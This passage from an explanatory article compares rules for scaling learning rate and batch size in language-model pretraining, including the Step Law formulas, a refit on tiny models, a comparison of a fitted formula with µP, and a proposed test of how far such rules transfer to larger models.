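Other researchers find different rules for long training. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube root for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For a run eight times as long, the cube root divides the learning rate by 2 and the square root divides it by 2.8. Johan Bjorck and colleagues at Microsoft found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, which would divide it by 1.9 to 4.3. The rate falls under all three rules, but by amounts that differ enough to matter in a very long run.

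### Fitted formulas

The best-known fitted formula is the Step Law, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million hours of processor time. If N is the number of weights, leaving out the embedding layer, and D the number of training tokens, the best peak learning rate and batch size are

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

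For a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues left this case out when fitting the formulas and trained 120 such models with different settings. The loss at the predicted setting was within 0.09 per cent of the best they found, while earlier formulas gave losses about 0.4 to 1 per cent above the best. The formulas also did well on mixture-of-experts models and on training data made up mostly of computer code. However, the next-largest model in the study had 540 million weights, so the test extrapolated model size by only a factor of about two.

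*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Step Law on models with 0.25 to 2 million weights. Formulas of the same form fitted well, but with different constants, and the best batch size again did not depend on model size. The original formula gave learning rates that were too high by a median factor of 4. For a million weights and 100 million tokens, it gives 0.027, while the refitted formula gives 0.007. The small models were also trained on simple children's stories with a far smaller vocabulary, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

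Extrapolating the refitted formulas to a billion weights and 100 billion tokens gives a learning rate of 0.0011, fairly close to the Step Law's 0.0016. But the extrapolated batch size is 6.3 million tokens, nearly six times the Step Law's value.

The formulas also disagree about the effect of more data. The table shows what each does to the learning rate:

| Formula | Ten times the weights | Ten times the data |
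|---|---|---|
| Step Law | × 0.19 | × 2.0 |
| Step Law, refitted to tiny models | × 0.31 | × 1.7 |
| Bjorck and colleagues | × 0.59 | × 0.48 |
| Zhou and colleagues | × 0.60 | × 0.45 |

The last row comes from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which kept the batch size fixed. Under the Step Law, the batch grows 3.7 times when the data grows tenfold. By the square-root rule, ten times the data would divide the learning rate by 3.2 with a fixed batch, but by only 1.6 with the Step Law's batch. The difference in batch size therefore explains part of the disagreement, but not why the Step Law raises the rate. The schedules also differed: Li and colleagues lowered the rate to nearly zero by the end of training, while Zhou and colleagues held it constant after a warm-up. A formula is therefore safe to use only with the batch sizes and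 schedule used to derive it.

### A direct comparison

Zhou and colleagues compared their formula with an extended version of µP on mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula did better at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.51 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when trained with the formula and 42.23 per cent with µP. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.81 and 40.58 per cent.

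They suggest that newer designs have removed the problem µP was meant to solve. Their models normalise certain quantities inside the attention calculation, and these did not blow up as the networks widened under ordinary scaling. When they removed this normalisation, the instability came back. They also searched for separate learning rates for four groups of weights and found no noticeable gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gained a good deal from separate tuning in models with the same kind of normalisation, perhaps because they tuned more hyperparameters over more types of component.

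The comparison is good evidence that µP does not always give the best setting for a large model. It is weaker evidence that fitted formulas are better in general, because it covers only one family of models and µP's result depends on which extensions the researchers combine with it.

### What the theorems leave open

A small and a large network have different objective functions, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't determine whether settings that work for one will work for the other. Suppose a digit network 100 times as wide as the original has the same row of scores, shifted two places towards lower learning rates. Its best rate is then 0.0001 instead of 0.01. It scores only 10 per cent at 0.01, so the original rate has to be divided by 100 rather than copied.

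If every rearrangement of the wide network's scores were equally likely, dividing by 100 would be no better on average than copying. The reason to divide is that the effects of many small weight changes add up across a network's width. This is the kind of problem-specific knowledge Wolpert and Macready ask for, and it also indicates where the rule should fail, such as in the embedding layer.

The derivation is not enough, though. Kosson and colleagues found that its main assumption is false for most of training, and that transfer worked only with a weight-decay rule that overrides µP's own scaling. Practitioners who use µP today rely largely on measurements, as users of fitted formulas do. Measurements support transfer only to models and training runs like those tested.

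### Testing how far transfer extends

Researchers could test how far a learning-rate rule holds as models grow by fixing the rule on models with fewer than 100 million weights and publishing its predictions for models with 1, 4 and 16 billion. At each of these larger sizes, they would train at the predicted learning rate, at half of it and at double. Loss is roughly a parabola in the logarithm of the learning rate, so three runs are enough to estimate the best rate, though researchers would need to repeat the runs with other random seeds to judge the noise.

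If the predicted rate stayed within about 20 per cent of the best rate at all three sizes, using the rule at 64 billion parameters would be reasonable. If the predicted rate were too high by factors of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 as size increased, it would probably be too high by a factor of about 2 at 64 billion. Developers could correct for an error that grew steadily like this, but not for one that changed direction from one size to the next.

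The same test should vary training length separately from model size, because the published rules differ most on training length. It should also include newer optimisers such as Muon, which adjusts each layer's table of weights as a whole. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid the changing alignment that undermines µP, but they tested only AdamW.
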